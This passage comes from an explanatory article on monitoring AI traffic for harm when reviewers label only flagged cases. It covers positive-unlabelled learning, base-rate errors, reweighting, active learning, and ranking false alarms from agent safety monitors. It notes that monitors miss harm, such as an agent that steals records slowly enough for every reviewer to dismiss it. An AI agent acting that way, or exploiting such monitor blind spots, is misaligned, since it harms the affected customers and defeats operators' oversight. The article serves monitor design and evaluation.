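If 0.1% of transcripts are harmful (π = 0.001) and the operator has 400 confirmed cases and a million unlabelled transcripts, training on these has a tighter upper bound on error than training on the confirmed cases and benign labels, unless the operator has more than about 905,000 benign labels. Actual performance may not match these bounds, but they suggest that a lack of benign labels is not the operator's main difficulty.

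### When the estimated loss falls below zero

The traffic term minus the subtracted term estimates an average loss on benign transcripts. That loss can't be negative, but the estimate can become negative if a flexible model, such as a large neural network, memorises the confirmed cases.

Suppose the classifier outputs +10 for each of the 400 confirmed cases and −10 for everything else. With logistic loss, a common choice for training, the loss on an output of this size is about 10 if the sign is wrong and almost zero if it is right. The traffic includes the 400 confirmed cases, so the traffic term is 400 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.004. The subtracted term is 0.001 × 10 = 0.010, so the estimated risk is about −0.006. But the classifier is wrong about all 600 hidden harmful transcripts, and its true risk is about +0.006. Doubling the outputs to +20 and −20 lowers the estimate to −0.012 while raising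 the true risk to 0.012, so training would keep making the outputs larger.

Kiryo and colleagues prevent this by not letting the benign part fall below zero:

R̃(f) = π E_P[loss(f,+)] + max{0, E_U[loss(f,−)] − π E_P[loss(f,−)]}

In the example, the maximum replaces −0.006 with 0, so larger outputs no longer bring any real benefit. The training procedure is also meant to undo the memorising. It processes the data in small batches, and whenever the benign part is negative for a batch, it adjusts the model to raise that part.

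"Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator" demonstrates the overfitting problem by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. With the unbiased risk estimator, the training loss went negative and the loss on new images rose. The non-negative estimator ended with the lowest loss on new images. In larger experiments with 1,000 labelled positives, it also beat ordinary training on positive and negative labels on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth. However, ordinary training had only about 250 to 560 negative examples in these experiments.

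Between 40% and 50% of the examples in the larger experiments were positive, and the batch rule may fail when harm is much rarer. About 37% of 1,000-transcript batches from the running example would contain no harmful transcripts. On such a batch, even a perfect classifier has a traffic term near zero, but the formula still subtracts 0.010. The procedure would treat the negative result as a sign of memorising and adjust the model in the wrong direction. Larger batches would help, and so would the procedure's tolerance setting, which allows slightly negative values, though Kiryo and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) raises a different objection, that both versions of the risk penalise mistakes on negative examples too little.

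### Why the data do not determine the base rate

Elkan and Noto's method requires c, and the risk formulas require π. If the confirmed cases come from the traffic itself, π equals the confirmed share of traffic divided by c, so either can be calculated from the other. But the data don't determine either without a further assumption.

Suppose the classifier from step 2 never gives a score above 0.4. Its scores are c × P(harmful | x), so several explanations fit equally well:

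| c | Chance of harm at the highest score | Base rate | Harmful transcripts without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.10% | 600 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.05% | 100 |
| 1.0 | 40% | 0.04% | 0 |

More data of the same kind would not help choose between them. The usual solution is to assume that some kinds of transcript are always harmful. The highest score then equals c, and the base rate is the largest one that fits the data. Elkan and Noto list the highest score as a possible estimate of c, but prefer the average from step 3 because the highest score depends on a single transcript. The average varies less, but needs the stronger assumption that every confirmed case is unmistakable.

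A compromise is to estimate c from a group of high-scoring transcripts. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 20 of the 50 highest-scoring transcripts in the part set aside. If all 50 are harmful, c is 0.4. Most research on positive-unlabelled learning has to rely on that assumption, but an operator can ask reviewers to read the other 30. If only 20 of those are harmful, c is 20 / 40 = 0.5, and the base rate is 0.08% instead of 0.1%.

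Sometimes the confirmed cases come from a separate source, such as a collection of known attacks. Their number then can't be used to estimate how much of the traffic is harmful, and Elkan and Noto cite a proof that the base rate can't be identified in this setting. An estimate has to come from the content alone, as the largest share of the traffic that could have the same make-up as the confirmed cases. This again gives the true base rate only if some kinds of transcript are always harmful. Otherwise the estimate is too high, because it includes harmless transcripts that look like attacks.

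### Errors in a very small base rate

An estimate of π that is too high by 0.001 is off by 0.2% if half of all transcripts are harmful, but it is twice the true value if only one in 1,000 is.

The ideal score under the unbiased risk is the true probability of harm multiplied by the ratio of the estimated base rate to the true one. If the estimate is twice the true value, a transcript that is 30% likely to be harmful scores 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 flags everything above 25%. For transcripts that are more than 50% likely to be harmful, the ideal score would be above 1. The formula subtracts more benign loss for these transcripts than the traffic contains, so training can lower the estimated risk without limit by raising their scores. If the estimate is half the true value, all the scores are halved, and a transcript that is certain to be harmful scores only 0.5.

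Kiryo and colleagues tested their method with base rates up to 20% too low or too high. On handwritten digits, larger errors did more damage, and underestimates did more damage than overestimates. On the other three datasets, an estimate 10% or 20% too high gave the best results. They suggest that a higher value makes the non-negative rule apply more often and so reduces memorising. These results are reassuring only for operators who can estimate the base rate to within 20%. At a base rate of 0.1%, that means an error of at most 0.02 percentage points. To get a standard error that small, reviewers would have to read about 25,000 randomly chosen transcripts, enough to find about 25 harmful ones. That is five times as many as they can read in the example.

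Theoretical guarantees are also weaker than they look when harm is rare. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) proves that an error in the base rate adds to the risk at most in proportion to that error. For a two-class monitor with losses between 0 and 1, the same reasoning shows that a base-rate error of 0.001 adds at most 0.002 to the risk. But if one case in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything has a total risk of only 0.001, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a monitor that is worse than having none.

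An operator who only needs a ranking is better off. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) trains a classifier to rank positive cases above unlabelled ones, focusing on a chosen range of false positive rates. According to the paper, this kind of ranking works better when π is small, because the unlabelled data are then mostly negative. The method also did well in many tests with a wrong base rate. However, the reported tests include a base rate of 20% and false positive rates up to 20%, while the example monitor has a base rate of 0.1% and a false positive rate of 0.46%.

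### The 2025 benchmark

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared 17 algorithms on two image datasets and two datasets of letters and digits. They found that many earlier comparisons were unfair because of how researchers prepared the unlabelled data.

The unbiased and non-negative risks assume that the unlabelled pool, U, has the same share of positives as all the traffic. But many experiments label some of the positives and remove them from the pool. In the running example, removing the 400 confirmed cases leaves 600 harmful transcripts among 999,600, or about 0.06%, but the formula still subtracts the loss for 0.1%. This mismatch grows as researchers label more positives, so these algorithms got worse as Wang and colleagues gave them more labels. Researchers can fix this by putting the confirmed cases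 back into U when computing the traffic term.

The table shows accuracy on four image tasks, two from each dataset, with different classes counted as positive. Half the classes were positive in each task, so guessing would score about 50%. "Corrected" means the confirmed cases went back into the pool.

| Method | CIFAR-10, task 1 | CIFAR-10, task 2 | ImageNette, task 1 | ImageNette, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
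| Unbiased risk | 80.2% | 66.2% | 71.1% | 60.4% |
| Unbiased risk, corrected | 85.9% | 77.2% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| Non-negative risk | 82.0% | 74.3% | 75.6% | 69.8% |
| Non-negative risk, corrected | 85.5% | 77.7% | 76.5% | 74.4% |
| CVIR | 85.5% | 78.5% | 78.8% | 76.6% |
| Dist-PU, corrected | 87.1% | 72.6% | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Holistic-PU | 50.2% | 55.6% | 51.2% | 56.1% |

No algorithm was best on all four tasks. Dist-PU, which makes the predicted share of positives match the base rate, was the best on one task and among the worst on another. The correction generally helped, but it lowered Dist-PU's accuracy on two of the four tasks. CVIR, a component of the (TED)ⁿ method that Elkind tested on malware, was the best or nearly the best on both ImageNette tasks and close to the best on CIFAR-10. The corrected non-negative risk, from a 2017 paper, stayed within about three percentage points of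 the best method on all four tasks. An operator has good reason to try one of these last two methods before anything more elaborate.

Wang and colleagues also address how to choose settings, such as the learning rate or when to stop training. Many papers choose them with a validation set that includes verified negatives, which someone who needs positive-unlabelled learning doesn't have. Bekker and Davis had made a similar complaint about testing these classifiers on fully labelled data. On the first CIFAR-10 task, Holistic-PU's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 50.2% when its settings were chosen without true labels. Every other method lost less than three points.

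Wang and colleagues recommend two measures that need no verified negatives. The first is *proxy accuracy*:

proxy accuracy = 2π × (share of confirmed cases flagged) + (share of all traffic not flagged)

On average, this score equals true accuracy plus π, so it ranks classifiers in the same order. For the old monitor, with a recall of 40%, the score is 0.0008 + 0.995 = 0.9958, and subtracting 0.001 gives the correct accuracy of 99.48%. But like accuracy, the score is higher for a monitor that never flags anything, which would score 1.

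*Proxy AUC* is the chance that a random confirmed case gets a higher score than a random unlabelled one. It also preserves the order of classifiers on average and doesn't require the base rate. In the running example, where 0.06% of the pool is harmful, a true AUC of 0.950 would give a proxy AUC of 0.9497. This makes it the more useful of the two for a monitor, as long as the confirmed cases are a random draw.

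Proxy AUC measures only the ranking, so the threshold needs a separate check. In the benchmark, one algorithm with settings chosen by proxy AUC had an AUC of 0.926 on the first CIFAR-10 task but an accuracy of exactly 50%, because it classified every image as positive. An operator who flags the 5,000 highest scores would avoid that failure. A high AUC still doesn't guarantee good results among those 5,000, because AUC averages over all false positive rates and the operator uses only rates up to 0.5%.

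Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark datasets were small. Positives were also hundreds of times more common in them than harm is in the running example. In *PU-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 2,880 evaluations of 18 methods on eight datasets, and also varied the share of positives that had labels and how biased the selection of those positives was. Wang and colleagues object that this study assumed a validation set with true labels, so its results may favour methods that depend on one.

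The standard methods also make no use of the benign labels an operator has. Reviewers in the running example cleared 4,600 transcripts, and Wang and colleagues say that even some negative data can greatly improve a classifier. Those transcripts are a biased sample because the old monitor flagged all of them. Treating them as typical benign traffic would bring back the problems of training only on reviewed cases. One algorithm in the benchmark, PUbN, can use biased negatives. The benchmark supplied only positive and unlabelled examples, so its results don't show how much the 4,600 labels would help.

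## Correcting for labels that are not missing at random

Basic positive-unlabelled learning needs the confirmed cases to be a random sample of all harmful transcripts, but cases found through a review queue are not. An operator who knows how likely each transcript was to be labelled can correct for this by giving labelled transcripts more or less weight in training.

### Weighting by the labelling probability

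In the first section's example of data missing at random, reviewers read one in 50 of the transcripts from new accounts and one in 800 of the rest. To make the labelled transcripts represent all the traffic, the operator counts each one from a new account 50 times and each of the others 800 times. In general, a labelled transcript gets this weight:

w = 1 / P(labelled | x)

*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each labelled transcript 1/p times in training, where p is the probability that it would be labelled. Each transcript then counts once on average, as it would if reviewers read everything. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that someone who sets the selection probabilities in advance knows the sample's bias exactly and can therefore correct for it exactly.

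The method requires that labels be missing at random given x and that every transcript have some chance of being labeled. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the second condition, known as *positivity*, rarely holds when human decisions determine which labels exist. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If courts release none of them, no weighting of the released defendants can show what people arrested for murder would have done if released.

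Flag-then-review breaks positivity for almost all traffic. In the running example, the 5,000 flagged transcripts had a labelling probability of 1 and the other 995,000 had a probability of 0. Software that applies the weights would not report an error, because it calculates them only for labelled transcripts, and each of those gets a weight of 1/1 = 1. The operator would get the same classifier as without the correction.

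### A random slice of the unflagged transcripts

To correct this, the operator has to give unflagged transcripts a chance of review. Suppose reviewers read the 5,000 flagged transcripts as before, plus 5,000 drawn at random from the 995,000 unflagged ones. Each unflagged transcript then has a 1 in 199 chance of being labeled, so those sampled each get a weight of 199. Since 600 of the unflagged transcripts are harmful, reviewers should expect to find about three in the sample.

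| | Harmful | Benign | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 400 | 4,600 | 1 |
| Random slice | 3 | 4,997 | 199 |
| Weighted total | 997 | 999,003 | |

The weighted totals are almost the same as the true totals of 1,000 and 999,000. The training data now has the right proportion of ordinary transcripts, such as requests for recipes, and of the harm that the old monitor missed.

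Weighting increases the variance, because so much depends on a handful of transcripts. The slice has about a 5% chance of containing no harmful transcripts, which would make the weighted count of hidden cases zero. It has about an 8% chance of containing six or more, which would make the count at least 1,194. The true number is 600, and the standard deviation of the weighted count is about 345.

Training suffers too, because three transcripts carry 60% of the harmful weight. If two of them come from the same scam, the classifier will train as if that scam made up 40% of all harm. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the harmful transcripts this gives 997² / (400 + 3 × 199²), or about 8, so the 403 harmful examples are worth about as much as eight equally weighted ones. The benign examples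 don't have this problem, because the slice contains nearly 5,000 benign transcripts.

The operator can lower the variance by sampling some unflagged transcripts more heavily than others, as long as every one keeps a known chance of review. Suppose 45,000 of them have middling scores and include 400 of the 600 hidden cases, while the other 950,000 have low scores and include 200. Reviewers can divide their 5,000 readings in different ways:

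| Middling scores read (weight) | Low scores read (weight) | Hidden cases found, on average | Standard deviation of weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 226 (199) | 4,774 (199) | 3 | 345 |
| 1,000 (45) | 4,000 (237.5) | 10 | 255 |
| 4,000 (11.25) | 1,000 (950) | 36 | 440 |

Moderately oversampling transcripts with middling scores triples the number of hidden cases found and makes the weighted count more precise. Heavy oversampling finds 36 cases to learn from but makes the weighted count less precise than plain random sampling does. This is because the 1,000 low-scoring transcripts in the sample have only about a one in five chance of including any harmful case, and any such case counts as 950.

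### Neural networks and large weights

Weights affect a large neural network less than one might expect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can separate the classes in its training data perfectly. This is probably because such a network can reduce the loss on a transcript with a weight of 199 without increasing the loss on one with a weight of 1.

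Two common training techniques, a penalty on large parameters and batch normalisation, restored some of the weighting's effect. But Byrd and Lipton point out that a developer has no way to know how large a penalty would produce the correct weighting. A small later study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached a similar conclusion with simple networks on synthetic data and images.

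Removing the bias caused by non-random selection may not improve the classifier. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) derives weights that correct the training loss for this bias. In linear regression, the weights gave better estimates from less data. But with neural networks trained on little data, leaving the bias uncorrected could help, because it discouraged overfitting.

An operator can still use the sample weights after training a neural network, for example by fitting a two-parameter curve to the weighted sample to rescale the network's scores. A curve this simple can't fit every label, so the weights still affect the fit. Rescaling corrects the general level of the scores but doesn't change their ranking.

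### Choosing transcripts to train on

A random slice is an inefficient way to find training examples. In *active learning*, the current classifier helps choose which cases people label next. OpenAI's 2022 moderation pipeline, an early published example from an AI developer, combined random, high-scoring and uncertain samples. Markov and colleagues compared this mix with purely random sampling. They began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data, then ran three rounds with each strategy. In each round they scored 500,000 samples of live traffic, had about 2,000 of them labelled and retrained the model.

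| Category | Random sampling | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Safe | 96.57% | 59.54% |

A batch of 2,000 would contain about 2 examples of self-harm if sampled randomly and about 37 if chosen by active learning. The ratio of about 20 is rough, because 0.09% of the roughly 6,000 random samples is only about five cases. After three rounds, the model trained with active learning also performed better in every category on a validation set of about 5,500 samples from live traffic.

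Selecting examples to label because they are more likely to be harmful finds more harm, but it also biases the training data. Some active learning methods may never find the best classifier, even with unlimited labels (Beygelzimer, 2008). *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, the paper that notes this problem, corrects the bias with weights and controls their variance.

A pipeline like OpenAI's can use these weights only because its random part gives even low-scoring transcripts some chance of being labelled. If several streams can select the same transcript, its labelling probability is 1 minus the probability that none of them selects it. To calculate this, the operator has to record the settings of every stream, and OpenAI's team changed the mixture over time. Markov and colleagues justify the random part more simply, as a way to keep some of the data consistent with live traffic.

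The random part can also include kinds of harm that the classifier wasn't trained on. Uncertainty sampling selects examples with scores near 0.5, but a classifier trained on phishing may give the slow copying of customer records a score of 0.03. Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested this in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, using target classes that made up about 1% of the data. They left known subgroups of the target class out of the initial labelled set, then compared how well random sampling and eight active learning strategies recovered them.

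On news articles, almost every strategy recovered the missing subgroup. On hate speech, strategies based on uncertainty recovered less of the missing subgroups than random sampling did. *Discriminative active learning*, which looks for cases that differ from those already labelled, recovered 55% of the missing subgroups without a significant loss of F1. Overall performance measures did not show these differences.

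An operator could therefore also send reviewers transcripts that look unlike anything they have read before. The random sample would still be needed because it gives every transcript a nonzero probability of being labelled, though it seldom reveals a new kind of misuse by itself.

### Differences between reviewers

Some operators have only old records and no random sample. If different people decided which cases to examine, the differences between those people can partly substitute for a random sample. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the choice of decision-maker as an *instrument*, a variable that affects whether a case gets labeled but is otherwise unrelated to the true label.

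Suppose an operator sends each transcript's summary to one of two analysts at random, and the analyst decides whether to open the full transcript and judge it. Among transcripts with the same x, Ana opens 10% and finds harm in 4% of all those sent to her. Ben opens 30% and finds harm in 7%. Random assignment means that both received the same mix, so the extra 20% that Ben opened contained an extra 3 percentage points of harm. The estimate is:

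P(harmful | x) = (7% − 4%) / (30% − 10%) = 15%

With more than two analysts, Chen and colleagues use a ratio of covariances:

P(harmful | x) = Cov(DY, Z | x) / Cov(D, Z | x)

Here D is 1 if the analyst opened the transcript, Y is 1 if it was harmful, and Z identifies the analyst.

The ratio gives the right answer only if the analysts differ in how readily they open transcripts and the operator assigns transcripts to them in a way unrelated to harm. Chen and colleagues prove that it also requires, roughly, that any hidden information that makes this difference between the analysts larger for some transcripts than for others be unrelated to harm. They call this condition very strong and often implausible.

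In the example, the condition fails if both analysts open the most suspicious summaries first. If Ben opens everything that Ana would have opened, the 15% applies only to the transcripts that he would open and she wouldn't. The 70% that neither would open are probably less likely to be harmful. If 2% of those are harmful, the true rate is 4% + 3% + 1.4% = 8.4%, so the estimate is nearly twice the true rate.

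Without the further condition, the analysts' records still limit the possible answers. At least 7% of the transcripts are harmful, because Ben found that many. At most 77% are, because he judged 23% benign. Chen and colleagues also train classifiers to minimise the worst error rate possible within such limits. For a two-class problem, each transcript's weight in training depends on its lower limit l and upper limit u:

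w(x) = max(2u − 1, 0) + min(2l − 1, 0)

A negative weight means the classifier should treat the transcript as benign, and the size of the weight determines how much the transcript counts. Limits of 7% and 77% give a weight of 0.54 − 0.86 = −0.32. A transcript that no analyst would open has limits of 0% and 100%, which give a weight of 0, so the classifier learns nothing from it. Nearly all the traffic in the running example is of this kind.

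Chen and colleagues tested their methods on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers who decided partly on information hidden from the classifier, then concealed the outcomes of the applications the officers rejected. Inverse-probability weighting based on the visible information did about as well as no correction. The instrument methods did better, and their advantage grew as the hidden information became more important. The worst-case version beat the exact version even when the condition for the exact version held, perhaps because a ratio of covariances is hard to estimate. Because the researchers assigned applications to the officers at random, the test doesn't show how the methods would perform if managers gave the difficult cases to their best analysts.

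### Cases on which experts agree

The hotline study by De-Arteaga and colleagues took the opposite approach and used cases on which call workers agreed. The researchers first trained a model to predict whether a worker would choose to investigate a call. They labeled calls with a predicted chance below 5% as negative, then used inverse-probability weights to correct for the remaining selection. Filling in these labels largely solved the problem in the altered data, where training on investigated cases alone had failed. It made no difference to overall performance in the real data, probably because workers confidently rejected few calls.

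Usually only one expert examines each case, so nobody can directly observe whether experts agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, infer agreement from a model of past decisions. They use *influence functions*, which estimate how much a prediction depends on each training example, to find out whose decisions the prediction depends on. When the model gives a 98% probability that experts would dismiss a case, the researchers treat this as agreement if the prediction depends on the decisions of many people, but not if it depends on those of one person who worked most of the night shifts.

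The approach assumes that experts are right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may also agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that telling these cases apart from the data requires further assumptions. If every analyst believes that small database exports are routine, all of them will dismiss an agent that steals records slowly, and the method will label its activity benign with high confidence. The risk is greater when copies of one language model do the first review.

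### Modelling the confirmation probability

Another option is to estimate the confirmation probability, c(x), and divide the classifier's scores by it. However, the data show only the product of c(x) and the chance of harm. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023), in *One-Class Classification Approach to Variational Learning from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, say that separating the two usually requires an assumption about how they are related, such as that c(x) rises and falls with the chance of harm. That assumption is not true of the slow copying of records.

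Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk avoid modelling c(x) by training a generative model to produce artificial examples of unlabelled harmful cases. A second model then picks out the real unlabelled cases that most resemble them. The base rate determines how many to pick (600 in the running example). The method did well in tests on real datasets, especially when few positive cases had labels. However, it requires the base rate, and it fails if the artificial examples don't resemble the harm that reviewers missed. The risk seems greatest for kinds of harm with few or no confirmed cases.

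Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, show that a classifier can learn to detect new harm that looks nothing like the confirmed cases, provided that benign traffic stays the same. They need confirmed cases, a pool of old traffic, a pool of new traffic, and the base rate in each pool. One version of their method has two steps:

1. Use the confirmed cases and the old traffic to estimate how likely each old transcript is to be benign. Weighted by that probability, the old traffic stands in for a sample of benign transcripts.
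2. Train a classifier on this benign sample and the new traffic. Whatever the new traffic contains beyond the expected benign transcripts must be harmful.

The basic version of step 1 requires confirmed cases that are typical of the harm in the old traffic. If the old traffic already contained slow copying that nobody had confirmed, that copying would end up in the benign sample.

Step 2 is fragile when harm is rare. In effect, it finds the make-up of new harm by subtraction:

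new harm = (new traffic − (1 − π) × benign traffic) / π

When the base rate π is 0.001, dividing by π multiplies any error in the subtraction by 1,000. If the operator launches a harmless new feature that accounts for 1% of traffic, the unexplained traffic will be about ten times as large as all the harmful traffic. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that spammers and malware writers change their behaviour much faster than ordinary users do. That is plausible for email, but AI products often gain new features, and ordinary users quickly find new uses for them.

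### Bounds that hold whatever the missing labels are

An operator who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate the best and worst cases. In the running example, the 995,000 unlabelled transcripts could all be benign or all be harmful, so the base rate must be between 0.04% and 99.54%, a range too wide to be useful.

The bounds narrow under the mild assumption that unflagged transcripts are no more likely to be harmful than flagged ones. At most 8% of unflagged transcripts would then be harmful, which means no more than 79,600 hidden cases and a recall of at least 0.5%. The operator could make the stronger assumption that unflagged transcripts are no more likely to be harmful than those just above the threshold. If 1% of the lowest-scoring flagged transcripts were harmful, there would be at most 9,950 hidden cases, and recall would be at least 3.9%. Each step requires more trust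 in the old monitor's ranking. If the monitor gives a large group of harmful transcripts very low scores, either limit could be wrong.

Bounds are more useful for comparing two monitors. When both monitors make the same decision about a transcript, its missing label can't affect which of them makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a new monitor flags everything the old one did except 1,000 transcripts that reviewers have judged benign. The new monitor makes fewer mistakes, whatever the missing labels are. If it also flags 1,000 transcripts that nobody has read, it may catch anywhere from 0 to 1,000 more harmful cases, and reviewers can find out how many by reading only those 1,000 transcripts.

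Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove a similar result for algorithms judged on both accuracy and fairness. In some cases the available data are enough to prove that an existing algorithm does not offer the best trade-off between the two. They can then construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups of people and no less fair, whatever the missing labels turn out to be. To get exact answers instead of bounds, they have to assume that labels are missing at random and that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled.

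### False alarms from agent monitors

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, studied what positive-unlabelled learning can do when the monitor has selected the known cases. They reversed the usual classes, so the known class is *safe* records of agents at work and the unlabelled pool is a mix of genuine and false alarms. They aimed to rank the alarms so that reviewers see the likely false ones first.

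The researchers used four combinations of three monitors and two benchmarks. Each combination had 40 verified-safe records that had not raised an alarm, a set of unlabelled alarms for training, and a separate set of alarms to rank. Of the 510 alarms to rank, 239 were false, and the false share ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across the combinations. These shares depend on how much harmful activity the benchmarks contain. In live traffic, where harm is rarer, the false share is usually much larger, as in the running example, where it is 92%.

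The researchers want to find false alarms, which are safe records that the monitor wrongly flagged. The known safe records are a poor guide to these because the monitor accepted all of them. A classifier that only learns to separate accepted records from alarms will reproduce the monitor's decisions.

Yan and colleagues scored the rankings by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. One common way to calculate it is to go down the ranking, note at each false alarm what share of the alarms so far were false, and average these shares. If three alarms come in the order false, genuine, false, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the AUPRC is 0.83, or 83 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores roughly the percentage of alarms that are false, which averages 49 over the four combinations.

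| Method | AUPRC | False alarms in the top 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's own score | 53.39 | 12.0 |
| Non-negative risk | 53.41 | 12.7 |
| SAR-EM, which models the monitor's selection | 54.11 | 12.0 |
| Small language model as judge | 57.78 | 18.0 |
| PULDA, the best existing method tested | 59.17 | 17.0 |
| Yan and colleagues' full method | 64.44 | 22.7 |

The classifier trained with the non-negative risk from the previous section ranked the alarms no better than the monitor's own score did, as one would expect if it had learned the monitor's decisions. But the comparison may be unfair to this method, because the researchers appear to have set its base rate, here the share of alarms that are safe, too low. They seem to have used an estimate of between 1% and 2.4% and tried values up to eight times as high. Even the highest of these, about 19%, is less than half of the lowest true share.

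Modelling the monitor's selection with SAR-EM wasn't enough either, as it did only slightly better. The full method first trains a classifier to tell the known safe records from the alarms, which shows the boundary between what the monitor flags and what it passes. It then shifts its representations of the safe records towards that boundary, so that they resemble false alarms more closely, and puts less weight on ranking plausible false alarms below the safe records. Next, it trains several models from different starting points and trains a single model to reproduce their typical ranking. Finally, it adjusts the ranking according to how the alarms relate to each other and to groups of safe records.

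Yan and colleagues added these parts one at a time. Their basic model scored 58.42, five points above the monitor's score. Adjusting for the monitor's selection raised this to 60.35, combining several models raised it to 61.92, and the final adjustment raised it to 64.44. Most of the improvement over the monitor therefore came from parts that were not specifically about selection. The full method's score also rose with the number of safe records, from 59.28 with 10 to 64.44 with 40 and 66.45 with 80.

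The language model in the comparison was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, which judged each alarm without being shown any examples. A current frontier model might do considerably better, so the results don't show that the full method would beat the best available judge.

A larger test used a third benchmark of 4,054 alarms, of which 638 (15.7%) were false. The monitors' own scores had an AUPRC of 16.98, about the same as a random ranking. The non-negative risk scored 19.40, PULDA 24.39 and the full method 28.72. The 5% of alarms ranked most likely to be false included 94 false alarms under the full method, 66 under PULDA and 34 under the monitors' scores.

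That top 5% is about 203 alarms, so more than half of the alarms that the method rated most likely to be false were genuine. An operator who automatically dismissed the whole group would have discarded over 100 real cases of unsafe behaviour. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only to set the order of human review, without dismissing any alarms.

The method also ranks only alarms, so it can't find harm that the monitor missed. The operator in the running example has the reverse problem, with confirmed harmful transcripts above the threshold and hidden ones below it. Shifting the confirmed cases towards the threshold might help a classifier find hidden cases just below it. Yan and colleagues did not test this, and it probably wouldn't help much to find harmful transcripts with very low scores.

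## Estimating how much harm a monitor misses in live traffic

Suppose the operator has trained a new monitor and wants to know whether it is better than the old one. Both score the same million transcripts, and the new monitor also flags 5,000. Its flags include 300 of the 400 harmful transcripts that reviewers have confirmed and 400 of the 600 that nobody has found. If the operator records every unlabelled transcript as benign and uses the result as test data, the measured values differ from the true ones as follows:

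| | Old monitor, measured | New monitor, measured | Old monitor, true | New monitor, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts flagged | 400 of 400 | 300 of 400 | 400 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Recall | 100% | 75% | 40% | 70% |
| Precision | 8% | 6% | 8% | 14% |

The new monitor has higher precision and recall than the old one, but its measured scores are lower on both. The old monitor was certain to score 100% recall because the only transcripts recorded as harmful are ones it flagged. The 400 extra harmful transcripts that the new monitor catches count as false alarms. Even a perfect monitor, which flagged all 1,000 harmful transcripts and nothing else, would have a measured precision of only 40%, and its measured recall would only match the old monitor's.

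Leaving the unlabelled transcripts out of the test data doesn't improve the estimate of recall, because the same 400 confirmed cases are still the only ones counted as harmful. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes could mislead regulators about whether a system is as accurate as the EU's AI Act requires.

As in the previous section's comparison, reviewers can find out which monitor is better by reading only the transcripts flagged by the new monitor that they haven't already read. Suppose the two monitors have 1,000 false alarms in common. Reviewers have then already read 1,300 of the new monitor's flags, and the other 3,700 contain the 400 extra harmful cases. After reading those, the operator knows of 800 harmful transcripts and measures a recall of 50% for the old monitor and 87.5% for the new one. Both figures are too high because they leave out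 200 harmful transcripts that neither monitor flagged. But the new monitor's precision is now correct, and so is the ratio between the two recalls. The new monitor catches 1.75 times as much harm as the old one, whatever the total. To measure how much harm both monitors miss, reviewers have to read transcripts that neither one flagged.

### Metrics that use confirmed and unlabelled cases

Some metrics avoid the need for verified benign cases. Besides the proxy AUC described earlier, there is the area under the lift curve, which Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Positive Unlabeled Learning*, propose for data with very few positive cases. The lift curve plots recall against the share of all traffic flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The operator can count the flagged share without any labels and measure recall on the confirmed cases alone. The area under this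 curve is closely related to AUC, where π is the base rate:

AUC − area under the lift curve = π × (AUC − 0.5)

At a base rate of 0.1%, the two differ by at most 0.0005, so both rank monitors in the same order. Jiang and colleagues prove that the area measured on confirmed cases approaches the true area as the test data grow, even if the operator doesn't know the base rate.

The proof assumes that every harmful transcript has the same chance of being confirmed. In the running example, the old monitor ranked all 400 confirmed cases in the top 0.5% of traffic, so its measured area is at least 0.995. If it ranked the other 600 harmful transcripts at random within the unflagged traffic, its true area would be about 0.70. This kind of metric can compare two new monitors on cases found independently of both, but it can't fairly compare either one with the monitor that selected the cases.

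### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles whether a man has cancer, only if his PSA is above a threshold. Few men with a low PSA have a biopsy, so little is known about how many of them have cancer. The resulting error in the test's measured accuracy is called *verification bias*. Schubert and colleagues describe it as closely related to selective labels.

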